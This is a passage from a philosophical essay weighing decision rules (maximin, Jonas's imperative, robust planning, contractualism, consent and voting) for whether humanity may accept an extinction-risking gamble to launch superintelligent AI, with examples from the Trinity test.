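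Jonas's rule protects humanity's essence as well as its existence, so it would presumably also forbid a gamble in which losing meant surviving as a machine's pets. The people in Rawls's thought experiment are protecting their own interests, whereas Jonas based his rule on a duty to ensure that there are people in the future. According to Philosophy World Democracy, this duty does not depend on anyone's rights or on getting something in return. Jonas's rule would therefore forbid the coin flip even if every living person wanted to take it.

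### A coin flip and one in a billion

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin absurd. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she must fly there the next day to take it. The plane might crash, so under maximin she must take the New York job, however safe the flight is and however much she wants to go. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

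Harsanyi objects that maximin makes a decision depend entirely on the worst possibility, however unlikely it is. If V is 2 and the risk of extinction is one in a billion, accepting the gamble almost doubles the expected value of the future. But under maximin, we should still refuse, just as we should refuse the coin flip. Jonas's rule has the same problem if it applies to every risk of extinction, however small.

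Defenders of Rawls reply that maximin can be a bad rule for everyday choices but the right one for a momentous choice that nobody can undo. But Harsanyi's traveller can't undo a plane crash either, and she should still take the flight. When a loss is permanent, we have good reason to take its probability seriously, and that includes taking account of how small it is.

Harsanyi also claims that maximin is sensible only when it leads to nearly the same choices as expected utility. This is true of the coin flip if V is below 2, because both rules favour refusing. If V is 35, expected utility favours accepting while maximin still favours refusing, and many people who would also refuse will not accept his view that expected utility is always right when the two rules conflict.

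### When refusing could also end in extinction

Harsanyi's example works only because he assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying soon if she stays in New York. But a taxi might hit her on the way to the dull job. Death would then be the worst outcome of both options, and maximin would give her no reason to prefer either job.

Maximin has the same difficulty with the extinction gamble. If people refuse the gamble, a pandemic or a nuclear war might still kill everyone, or somebody else might build the AI. Both options then have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks a 50% risk of extinction equally with a 0.001% risk. If one kind of extinction were slightly more painful than the other, maximin would favour avoiding that kind, whatever the probabilities.

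When the worst-off people in two societies are equally badly off, Rawls breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off. We can apply the same rule to outcomes instead of people. Accepting and refusing both risk extinction, so we compare their next-worst outcomes, which are the good future if we accept and the baseline if we refuse. The good future is better, so under this rule we should accept, even if accepting has a 99% risk of extinction and refusing has a 1% risk.

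Jonas's rule avoids the tie if only deliberate acts count as staking humanity. People who refuse the gamble still face pandemics and asteroids, but not because they deliberately took those risks. But suppose an incoming asteroid has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the only way to deflect it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. On this reading, the rule would forbid deflecting the asteroid.

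It would be more sensible to choose whichever option makes extinction less likely. This rule gives the right answer about the asteroid, and it rules out the coin flip unless refusing is at least as dangerous. But it is close to Bostrom's Maxipok and has the same weakness of ignoring how good the better future would be.

### Ignoring very small risks

Another repair is to ignore the worst outcome if its probability is low enough. Häggström thinks there must be some such limit, because people cross streets despite the tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He puts that chance above one in 10³⁰.

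Deciding where the limit should be is harder. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. He does not commit to a figure, but he puts his limit far below the current risk from AI, which he believes is well above 10%.

Any exact limit will be somewhat arbitrary. If the limit is one in a million, a project with a risk just above it is forbidden whatever its benefits, while a risk just below it is ignored. As with the Faust parameter, the limit also has to apply to the whole project, not to each release.

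The limit doesn't remove the tie either, unless the risk from refusing is below it. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, which is consistent with a risk of almost 20%. With a limit of one in a million, extinction would probably count as a possible outcome of both options, so maximin would again give no answer.

### When the probability is only a range

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a version of maximin for people who can't settle on one probability. The chooser lists all the probabilities she finds plausible, works out each option's expected utility under each of them, and judges the option by the lowest of these values.

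This rule gives an answer for the earlier chooser, who had a V of 2 and could say only that p lies between 20% and 70%. Accepting is worth 1.6 if p is 20% and 0.6 if p is 70%. She uses the lower value, 0.6, and refuses because refusing is worth 1. She would accept only if V were about 3.3 or more. If she thought the risk was at most one in a billion, she would accept with a V of 2, so the rule avoids Harsanyi's objection.

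Someone less pessimistic could also give the best case some weight, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951. With the same figures, she should refuse only if she gives the worst case at least 60% of the weight.

Both rules depend heavily on which probabilities count as plausible. If the range includes Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the cautious chooser needs a V of 10,000 to accept. The rules add caution only when the odds are uncertain, however bad those odds are. If everyone agrees that p is exactly 50%, the range shrinks to a single figure and both rules become ordinary expected utility, so a V above 2 is enough.

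The economist Florian Mudekereza studies a planner who also worries that her whole list of probabilities might be wrong. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) opens with experts who disagree about whether AI will bring medical advances or cause human extinction. His planner imagines an adversary who can move the probabilities away from any on her list to hurt her, but who faces a penalty that grows with the size of the move. A number λ sets the size of the penalty, and a lower λ means the planner is more afraid that her list is wrong.

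Suppose her only estimate is that p is 50%, with V at 2 and λ at 1. The adversary raises the risk of extinction to 88%, which lowers the expected value of accepting from 1 to 0.24. The penalty adds back 0.33, so accepting is worth 0.57 and she refuses. In general, when the baseline is safe, her break-even risk is

(e^(−1/λ) − e^(−V/λ)) / (1 − e^(−V/λ)).

| Planner's λ | Break-even risk, V = 2 | V = 10 | Highest for any V |
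|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (no fear of error) | 50% | 90% | no limit below 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 79% | 82% |
| 1 | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

This rule comes closer than maximin to what many people want from a rule against staking everyone. With λ at 1, no prize could justify the coin flip, but the planner would accept a one-in-a-billion risk. It also works when refusing is dangerous. If λ is 0.25, V is 2 and refusing carries a 10% risk of extinction, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 12%, whereas a planner with no fear of error would accept up to 55%.

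Choosing λ is difficult. A planner who follows this rule with a single estimate behaves exactly like someone who thinks there is a limit to how good the future can be, and that limit depends on λ. Someone who wants to forbid the coin flip can pick a λ that forbids it, and someone who wants to accept it can pick a higher one.

The planner also has to decide whose estimate to start from. Mudekereza proves that, under his assumptions, a planner who fears error will adopt one person's belief rather than average everyone's. She chooses the belief that makes her best available policy look most valuable. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 90%, with V at 2 and λ at 1. If she can only accept or refuse, she adopts the optimist's 10% and accepts, despite her fear of error.

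*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reaches a related result about a planner who must follow any preference that everyone shares. If the sets of probabilities that people find most plausible have no member in common, the planner must ignore at least one person's preferences entirely. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's sets probably don't overlap.

### The Trinity test

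The Manhattan Project physicists faced a possible extinction risk in practice before the Trinity test in July 1945. They worried that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller's report on this danger dates from August 1946, though Häggström describes it as if they had written it before the test.

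The fire could spread only if the heated air gained more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They conclude in their abstract, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", whatever the temperature.

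They were less certain at the end of the report. They could not rule out some more complicated way for the atmosphere to burn. They wrote that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted more research because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Later calculations ruled out a runaway fire, but nobody had them in 1945.

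Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 how much risk he had been willing to accept. According to Nautilus, he had decided the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million. A coin flip is about 170,000 times as risky as the first figure and 1.5 million times as risky as the second.

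Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Maximin and Jonas's rule, which his remark resembles, would each have stopped the test unless the risk was zero or refusing also risked extinction. In practice, he applied a limit on probability, three in a million. That limit was not outlandish if we count only people then alive, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion of them equals about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war had caused on an average day.

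Compton's account is weak evidence of how anyone made the decision, since he gave it 14 years later and reports of what he said conflict. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said it had never occurred to him that the test would ignite the atmosphere.

A limit that low is also hard to apply, because the calculation itself might be wrong. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in the physics, and such a mistake meant a 1% chance of ignition, that alone would add ten in a million to the risk, more than three times Compton's limit. For AI, nobody has a calculation comparable to the one for nitrogen. Even if research halved a 50% risk every year, the risk would take 18 years to fall below three in a million.

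## Whether the gamble can be justified to each person

A person whose life is at stake may want to know why anyone else is entitled to risk it, however good the gamble looks for the world as a whole. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built his moral theory, contractualism, around such demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. Unlike the people in Rawls's theory, who choose principles without knowing who they are, the people in Scanlon's know their own age, health and hopes, and they consider others because they want to be able to justify themselves to those others.

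*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes a greater burden principle, under which you cannot reasonably reject a rule for burdening you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. People may also object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people were watching, a utilitarian would have to leave him there until the match ended. Scanlon would rescue him, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

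This refusal to add up, or aggregate, complaints also limits what contractualists can say about extinction. Each person can complain about losing their own life, but not on behalf of all eight billion people. If everyone runs a 50% risk of death for the same possible benefit, the strongest complaint is therefore no stronger than if only one person ran that risk.

### Complaints before and after

Contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, while ex post contractualists look at how people end up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Bob, who is killed by a careful driver while walking his dog. Beforehand, driving gave Bob many benefits and a tiny risk of death, but as things turned out, he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive.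 If his death gives him a decisive complaint, all driving is wrong. Scanlon favoured the ex post version in 1998, but he and most other contractualists now prefer the ex ante version or a mixture of the two.

The philosopher Johann Frick's main argument for the ex ante version uses a choice between two vaccines. Rüger (2018) sets it out with numbers in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless a government acts. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second is worth 9.99 on average.

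About a thousand children would die after receiving the second vaccine, and each would lose far more than the use of a leg. An ex post contractualist therefore chooses the first vaccine. Frick chooses the second, because the government could truthfully tell every child, including those who later died, that it had done what was best for them at the time.

The same reasoning seems to permit the extinction gamble. On Bostrom's figures, a coin flip raises average remaining life from 40 years to 700, so a developer could tell each person that launching was in their interest. Aaron James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also recommends the ex ante version, since ex post objections would make most public policy hard to justify. But he recognises that a contractualist who looks only at expected outcomes may end up doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That happens with the gamble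 when everyone has the same prospects. Each person's break-even risk is then the one Bostrom calculated, so refusing to add up gains and losses across people makes no difference.

### When everyone shares one fate

Rüger objects that the ex ante version can hide the sacrifice of one person for others. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages with permanent but fairly minor disfigurements. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. But if the boxes are opaque and any hostage could be in the weak one, letting the person in it die gives each hostage the better prospect, 9.62 out of 10 compared with 9.52. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should make it acceptable to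 kill someone.

The extinction gamble avoids this objection because either everyone dies or everyone lives longer, so nobody dies for the benefit of others.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) examines how much a shared fate matters. In his cases, a government must stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen, either in a way that causes one man in Florida to lose a leg or in a way that endangers forty million Californians. The form of the danger to the Californians varies between cases.

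| Danger to the Californians | Risk to each person | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| A giant roulette wheel kills exactly one person | 1 in 40 million | 100% |
| Each person faces a separate gun that might fire | 1 in 40 million | 63% |
| A gas kills either everyone or no one | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |

In every row, the expected number of deaths is one. An ex ante contractualist considers only the tiny risk to each Californian, and so would save the man's leg in all three cases. In the roulette wheel case, an ex post contractualist can count the eventual victim's complaint against dying at full strength. In the gas case, even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying, so the two versions of contractualism agree if complaints weaken as the probability of harm falls.

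Steuwer, who defends a form of the ex ante view, uses the gas example to criticise his opponents. They accuse ex ante contractualists of neglecting victims whom nobody can identify in advance, but he argues that they would themselves risk forty million lives to save one leg.

The extinction gamble is like the gas case, but with much worse odds. With Bostrom's figures, each person's complaint against accepting a coin flip is half of 40 years, or 20 years. Their complaint against refusing is half of the extra 1,360 years, or 680 years. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability must therefore accept the coin flip if an ex ante contractualist does.

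She might refuse to discount so serious a complaint. But Endörfer allows a full ex post complaint only if somebody is almost certain to suffer the harm, and a coin flip falls well short of that. Ex post contractualists are then in the odd position of having a strong objection to a flight path that will almost certainly kill one farmer, while having to discount complaints about a coin flip with everyone's life by the odds of the harm.

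Another possibility is to judge the launch by its actual outcome, so that it is wrong if everyone dies and permissible if everyone lives. This standard doesn't help a developer decide whether to launch, and nobody would be left to apply it if everyone died.

Ex ante and ex post contractualism also give different verdicts on the machine that kills half of humanity at random and gives the other half 1,400 years of life. An ex ante contractualist treats it just like the coin flip. An ex post contractualist has reason to prefer the coin flip, even though the machine would be certain to leave survivors, because the machine is also certain to kill four billion people, each of whom has a full complaint.

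Whether a contractualist must reject the machine outright depends on how she measures a burden. Each person the machine kills loses 40 years, while each potential survivor would lose 1,360 years if it went unused. But someone who dies at thirty ends up much worse off than someone who dies at seventy without another thousand years, and many contractualists would give priority to preventing the early death.

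Steuwer's own view complicates this, because he gives full weight to people whose fate is already fixed, even if nobody knows who they are. If a government knows that one Californian has a gene that will make a dust cloud fatal, that person has a full complaint against releasing it. An AI's goals might also be fixed before its launch, in which case everyone is already doomed or nobody is, and the 50% reflects only the developer's ignorance. But the developer, unlike the government, doesn't know whether anyone is doomed, so it is unclear whether Steuwer's reasoning about the Californian applies to AI.

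Refusing to aggregate people's complaints has troubling implications when a shared risk is small. In Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. A government can either protect them or pay to save Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but each resident's complaint is only 0.05% as strong as Donald's, so it seems the government must save him. Curran finds this hard to accept. She suggests that contractualists could instead assess a whole programme of disaster protection, which would be almost certain to save somebody eventually.

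Reducing a 50% risk of extinction from AI to 49% would save eighty million lives in expectation, but each person's complaint would be only 1% as strong as that of someone certain to die. Refusing the coin flip altogether removes a 50% risk of death from each person, so their complaints are far too strong to dismiss on that basis. Contractualism is therefore better suited to judging the coin flip than small reductions in risk.

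### Three people with different lives ahead

Not everyone has 40 years left. Suppose Nadia is 25 and has 55 years left, Paul is 50 and has 32, and Ruth is 80 and has nine. The lifespan formula used earlier gives each a different break-even risk.

| Person | Years left without the gamble | Average years after a coin flip, if success adds 20 | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years | Break-even risk if success brings 1,400 years |
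|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 55 | 37.5 | 27% | 96% |
| Paul | 32 | 26 | 38% | 98% |
| Ruth | 9 | 14.5 | 69% | 99% |

If success brings 1,400 years, the coin flip improves everyone's prospects. If it adds only 20 years, Nadia loses 17.5 years on average and Paul loses six, while Ruth gains 5.5. Nadia's complaint against accepting is more than three times as large as Ruth's complaint against refusing, so Nadia can reasonably reject the coin flip.

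Nadia could still do so even if there were a hundred people in Ruth's position for every one in hers. With those numbers and no one in Paul's position, a planner who maximised total years of life would accept a risk of up to 68%. A contractualist instead compares the strongest complaint on each side, so Nadia's complaint outweighs Ruth's once the risk exceeds 38%, however many people are as old as Ruth.

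Ruth has a real complaint too, since she loses a good chance of living into her hundreds if people refuse the gamble. But the only way to give her that chance is to put Nadia's life at risk. Scanlon discusses a similar contrast in medicine. Doctors may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, but they may not let the one die to transplant her organs into the other five. Ruth would be like a patient who dies because no organ is available. She would lose something valuable, but nobody would owe it to her if providing it meant risking Nadia's life.

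Nadia differs from the unwilling donor because she might gain 20 years herself. If the risk were below 27%, that possible gain would make the gamble worthwhile for her, and Ruth could fairly complain if people refused it. At 50%, Nadia would be risking her life mainly for Ruth's benefit.

Even the 1,400-year prize may not satisfy everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology but lives under a busy flight path. Falling debris might kill him, and he expects no benefit from flying. One reply is that Jeb gains from living in a society where people may pursue their own plans, even when this puts others at slight risk. That reply is good when the risk is one in a million, but it would be a poor one to give somebody who wanted only an ordinary lifespan and faced a 50% chance of losing it.

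Contractualists consider the reasons that people in a given position normally have, so not every unusual preference can block a principle. But wanting to keep the life one has is a normal reason. To set aside an objection based on it, a developer would have to show that the objection was unreasonable, and a calculation of average lifespan does not show that.

Contractualists also judge general principles, which other people could act on. A principle that lets one developer take a coin flip for 1,400-year lives presumably lets the next one do the same. If five developers did so, and early success didn't stop later attempts, the chance of surviving them all would be one in 32. Nadia would then get 44 years on average, less than the 55 she already has. So she could reject the principle even though a single coin flip would be in her interest.

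Nadia may also object to how somebody exposes her to the risk. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, city officials who have to remove hazardous waste know that public warnings would lead to more injuries than secrecy, because the warnings would attract a few reckless people. Contractualists still favour the warnings, since people have good reason not to want officials to hide such information from them. Nadia could likewise object to a developer that kept its risk estimate secret, even if the launch improved her prospects. Whether the developer would also need her actual agreement is a separate question.

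### Whether the old have the stronger claim

The comparison between Nadia and Ruth treated a year of life as equally important for both. Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. He argues that this favours launching superintelligence sooner, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose, and those close to death can't wait for better odds.

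In the example with 20 extra years, the coin flip makes Nadia, Paul and Ruth lose an average of 18 years between them. If we divide each person's gain or loss by the years they have left, Nadia's loss counts as 0.32, Paul's as 0.19 and Ruth's gain as 0.61, so her gain slightly outweighs their losses. The break-even risk for the group rises from 38% to 52%. This steep weighting makes an extra year for Ruth count about six times as much as one for Nadia. A contractualist who compared only Nadia's and Ruth's complaints would accept the coin flip if Ruth's years counted at least 3.2 times as much as Nadia's.

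The argument assumes that Ruth is the worst off, which is true if we count only the years people have left. But Ruth will live to 89, Paul to 82 and Nadia to 80, so if we count whole lives, priority for the worst off favours Nadia. Bostrom expects medical progress to lengthen the lives of the young, and he thinks that in rich countries, people who are now about 80 have the shortest total lifespans. If so, counting whole lives would also favour speed in rich countries. He leaves the answer open for poor countries, where infant mortality is higher.

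Bostrom rejects the idea that people have a weaker claim simply because they have already lived longer. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He thinks their claims are equally strong, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger. This seems right, but both patients will die young without the drug, so someone could agree with him about them and still think that Nadia, who might die at 25, has a stronger claim than Ruth, who has already had 80 years.

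The "full cup" view, on which life beyond about seventy adds little, supports Nadia more strongly. It makes the young the worst off, because a failed launch would take away the rest of their seventy years. In its strictest form, the view holds that years past seventy add nothing, so Nadia has 45 valuable years ahead of her, Paul has 20 and Ruth has none. A longer life would then give Nadia and Paul no reason to accept any risk. They would accept a risk of up to 50% if success made life twice as good, while Ruth would have nothing to gain or lose.

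Bostrom may be right that a healthy person of 90 would have good reason to want more years. Nadia can agree that Ruth would benefit from living longer and still object that it is worse to die at 25 than at 89. So giving priority to the worse off supports a risky launch only if we measure disadvantage mainly by how soon people will die.

### Compensation

Societies often justify risky activities partly by compensating the people harmed. Endörfer imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten will be hurt. The philosopher Rahul Kumar thinks imposing this risk can be justified to them if airlines take proper care and anyone injured has a claim to compensation.

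Endörfer argues that the ex ante version can't fully support that claim. If $1 million would make up for losing an arm, the compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of losing one is only $1. Everyone under the flight path might receive a dollar in advance, and the farmer who then lost his arm would get nothing more. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection. The ex post version avoids it because the injured farmer's complaint is about the arm he has lost.

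Neither kind of contractualist could require compensation after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A developer could pay people beforehand. If success would add 20 years to Nadia's life, the coin flip would still shorten her life by 17.5 years on average. At the $250,000 a year that Jones uses for Americans, the payment would be about $4.4 million, but she might die before she could spend it.

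The developer could instead promise her a larger share of the benefits if the launch succeeds. She would break even on the coin flip if her 75 years after a success were about one and a half times as good as her life today. Such a promise could make the gamble fair to her, but it would give the developer little reason to be careful, because the developer would pay only if nothing went wrong. An airline, by contrast, has to pay when its planes injure people.

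### People who will never be born

All the complaints so far belong to people now alive. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people to suffer or die, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two reasons.

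Scanlon excludes impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle, so the end of civilisation doesn't count. People whom extinction would prevent from ever existing don't count either, because we can wrong only people who exist at some time. They bear no burden and are owed no justification.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think contractualists can say more on her behalf. They draw on Parfit's last paper, in which he argued that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. The girl's life would have been good for her, so by preventing it we fail to give her a benefit, even though we don't make her worse off. They argue that a contractualist who thinks only burdens matter needs a reason for ignoring such benefits.

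One reason not to count the complaints of people who are never created is that there are far too many such people. Almost anything we do affects who will be born, so if each person we failed to create had a complaint as strong as an existing person's, nearly every action would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the claims of possible people need not be as strong as those of existing people.

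Even if these claims count, they don't clearly favour refusing the gamble. The girl might be born only if people refuse, because a successful launch would change how couples meet and when they have children. Other children would be born only after a success. If the girl would live for 80 years, her complaint against accepting is 80 years. A boy who would live for 1,400 years after a success has a 50% chance of existing if people accept, so his complaint against refusing is 700 years. Counting the claims of the unborn could therefore strengthen the case for the gamble, if people born after a success would live that long.

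Curran avoids these problems by assuming that future people have the same kinds of complaint as people alive now, and that our choices don't affect how many of them there will be. She still finds their complaints weak, because most projects meant to help the distant future would change each person's prospects only slightly. That reason doesn't apply to the coin flip, which could reduce humanity's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. But the coin flip also violates her second assumption, since extinction would reduce the number of future people to zero.

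Contractualists can still count living people's wish for humanity to continue. James notes that, for Scanlon, the value of nature can strengthen a person's own complaint against environmental damage. The value of humanity's survival could similarly strengthen a living person's complaint against the gamble. If success adds 20 years to Ruth's life, the coin flip gives her 5.5 more years on average. She should still refuse it if the end of humanity would be as bad for her as losing more than 11 years of her life. That is only slightly more than the nine years she has left, and a grandmother could easily care that much about what happens after her death.

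## Who has to agree before everyone is put at risk

A woman who drives blindfolded around an empty airfield risks only her own life. If she does the same in a town centre, most of us think she wrongs the people on the pavement, even if she hits nobody. They seem to have a right not to face serious danger from her unless they agree to it. If people have such a right, a developer who accepts the gamble on everyone's behalf violates the right of about eight billion people, whether or not anyone dies.

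*Consenting to Geoengineering*, by the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, examines a similar case, since deliberately altering the climate would also affect everyone on Earth. Wong gives a political and a moral reason for wanting people's consent. Politically, whoever makes the decision needs the authority to make it for others. Morally, anyone who exposes a person to serious harm owes that person a justification, even with the authority to decide.

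### Which risks need permission

A strict right against risk would forbid driving and flying, since drivers and airlines endanger people without asking them. Defenders of the right therefore need to explain why it forbids driving blindfolded but allows driving carefully.

A coin flip with someone's life is 500,000 times as dangerous as the one-in-a-million risk from falling debris in Endörfer's example, so any sensible limit on the risk one person may impose on another would rule it out. But if a million strangers each exposed you to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, you would have a 63% chance of dying, even though none of them had exceeded that limit.

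Another answer is that careful driving benefits nearly everyone, including pedestrians, who eat food delivered by lorry. If success brings 1,400 years of life, a developer could likewise claim that the gamble benefits nearly everyone. But a surgeon who operates on a competent patient against his will wrongs him, even if the operation was his best chance. We excuse drivers from asking because the risk is tiny and asking everyone would be impossible. It might be impossible for a developer to ask everyone too, but the risk the developer imposes is not tiny.

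Some philosophers look instead for a fair exchange of risks. My neighbour and I endanger each other by driving, but we each give up a little safety for the freedom to travel, and we both come out ahead. A general permission to launch superintelligence would not be an exchange of this kind. Hardly anyone could use it, so most people would get nothing in return for granting it. A launch would still be fairer than running a factory that poisons only the people downstream, because the developer would share the danger with everyone else.

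### Why a patient's veto does not scale up

In medicine, the rule for serious risks is to ask the patient and stop if he says no. Plato argued against democracy by comparing ruling to medicine, where a sick man has to go to a doctor. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, a single untrained patient can veto some treatments in modern medicine.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, notes that medicine typically involves one patient at a time. If one patient refuses an operation, others can still have it. Nobody can stay out of the extinction gamble while others go ahead, so one person's refusal must either stop the gamble for everyone or have no effect. If one refusal is enough to stop it, the gamble will almost certainly never happen. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance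 of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about one in 3,000.

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would have prevented much of the technological progress that made people richer. But he quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that informed consent, an idea from medicine, is a poor fit for projects that affect whole societies, but he still thinks AI companies need some kind of collective consent.

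The usual objection to giving everyone a veto is weaker for a near coin-flip risk of extinction than for ordinary projects. Letting any individual block a railway or a power station would be disastrous, but those projects didn't carry a 50% risk of extinction. Humanity would have lost very little so far if the veto had applied only to risks of that size. Such a veto would still give enormous power to one spiteful or confused person, which is a reason to require less than unanimous agreement.

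Wong describes further problems that a veto would not solve. People who are not yet born cannot consent, and living people may not be able to give informed consent because scientists themselves may not understand the risks of a new technology.

### Agreement that nobody gave

Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that he would agree. A developer might similarly assume that people would agree to a coin-flip risk of extinction. On Bostrom's figures, taking it adds 660 years to the average person's life expectancy, so perhaps everyone would accept it if they thought clearly.

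This is hypothetical consent, and Wong doubts that it can justify what actual consent would. He cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. Nobody may take it from him for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. If the real justification for the sale or the launch is that it would be good for people, that benefit has to be enough to justify it without any appeal to consent.

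Whether people would agree also depends on what we assume about them. If they care only about their expected years of life, they would accept the coin flip. If they follow maximin and face no danger from refusing, they would reject it. Guessing is harder to justify here than with an unconscious patient in an emergency room, because most people can be asked.

Another shortcut is to infer consent from what people do. Millions use chatbots, and their money and data help develop the next model. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Someone could take this as evidence that people know the danger and have chosen to accept it.

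But a person who asks a chatbot to draft an email has agreed, at most, to the terms of that service. In 1748, David Hume ridiculed the idea that citizens consent to their government by staying in the country, comparing them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Using a chatbot is even weaker evidence of consent to the risk of extinction, because giving it up would not make the user any safer, and people who have never used one face the same risk.

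Wong also objects that people may apply different values when they shop than when they decide what should happen to the world. And someone has to judge which choices are similar enough to count, which gives experts the power to announce what everyone else has accepted. In any case, the risks people take in daily life would count against the gamble, because almost nobody accepts a 50% chance of death unless they are already close to dying.

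### Votes and governments

A vote at least involves asking people. Suppose humanity consists of five equal groups, whose break-even risks are 1%, 5%, 20%, 55% and 90%, and everyone votes for any gamble whose risk is at or below their own break-even risk.

| Share of voters who must agree | Highest risk that would pass |
|---|---|
| More than half | 20% |
| Two thirds | 5% |
| Everyone | 1% |

A gamble with a 50% risk of extinction would get 40% of the vote and fail. It would win a simple majority only if the median voter's break-even risk were at least 50%. Requiring a larger majority gives more power to cautious people, and a veto is the extreme case, where any one person can block the gamble.

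Suppose 51% of people vote to take the gamble. The other 49%, about 3.9 billion people, would then face an even chance of death against their will. People who lose an ordinary vote usually have good reasons to accept the result, because they will win other votes and can try to reverse the decision at the next election. If this gamble fails, everyone dies, including those who voted against it, and there will be no later election to reverse it.

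Most societies leave large decisions to elected governments instead of holding a vote on each one. Wong reports a proposal by Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer that a decision about geoengineering is legitimate if legitimate political institutions make it, provided they represent everyone affected and respect people's moral rights. If the United States Congress decided to gamble on human extinction, it would fail the first condition, because it represents only about 4% of the people at risk. If people have a right not to have their lives risked on a coin flip, any government that took the gamble would fail the second condition, even if it was fairly elected.

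Governments do sometimes force unwilling people to risk death, most obviously when they conscript soldiers. But they usually justify conscription by the danger of not fighting rather than the benefits of winning. They also exempt children and, in many countries, conscientious objectors, but no one can be exempted from a risk of human extinction.

So far, no legislature has voted on anything like the gamble. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that President Trump had encouraged AI companies to police themselves and that Congress had not regulated them, though this might change after the Democrats' midterm victory. A government that leaves companies alone has not agreed to the risk on anyone's behalf, and may not have made a decision at all.

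### What pollsters have asked the public

No one seems to have asked a representative sample of people whether they would take the gamble, or what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much better future. Pollsters have mostly asked how likely people think extinction is, how much they worry about it, and whether companies should slow down.

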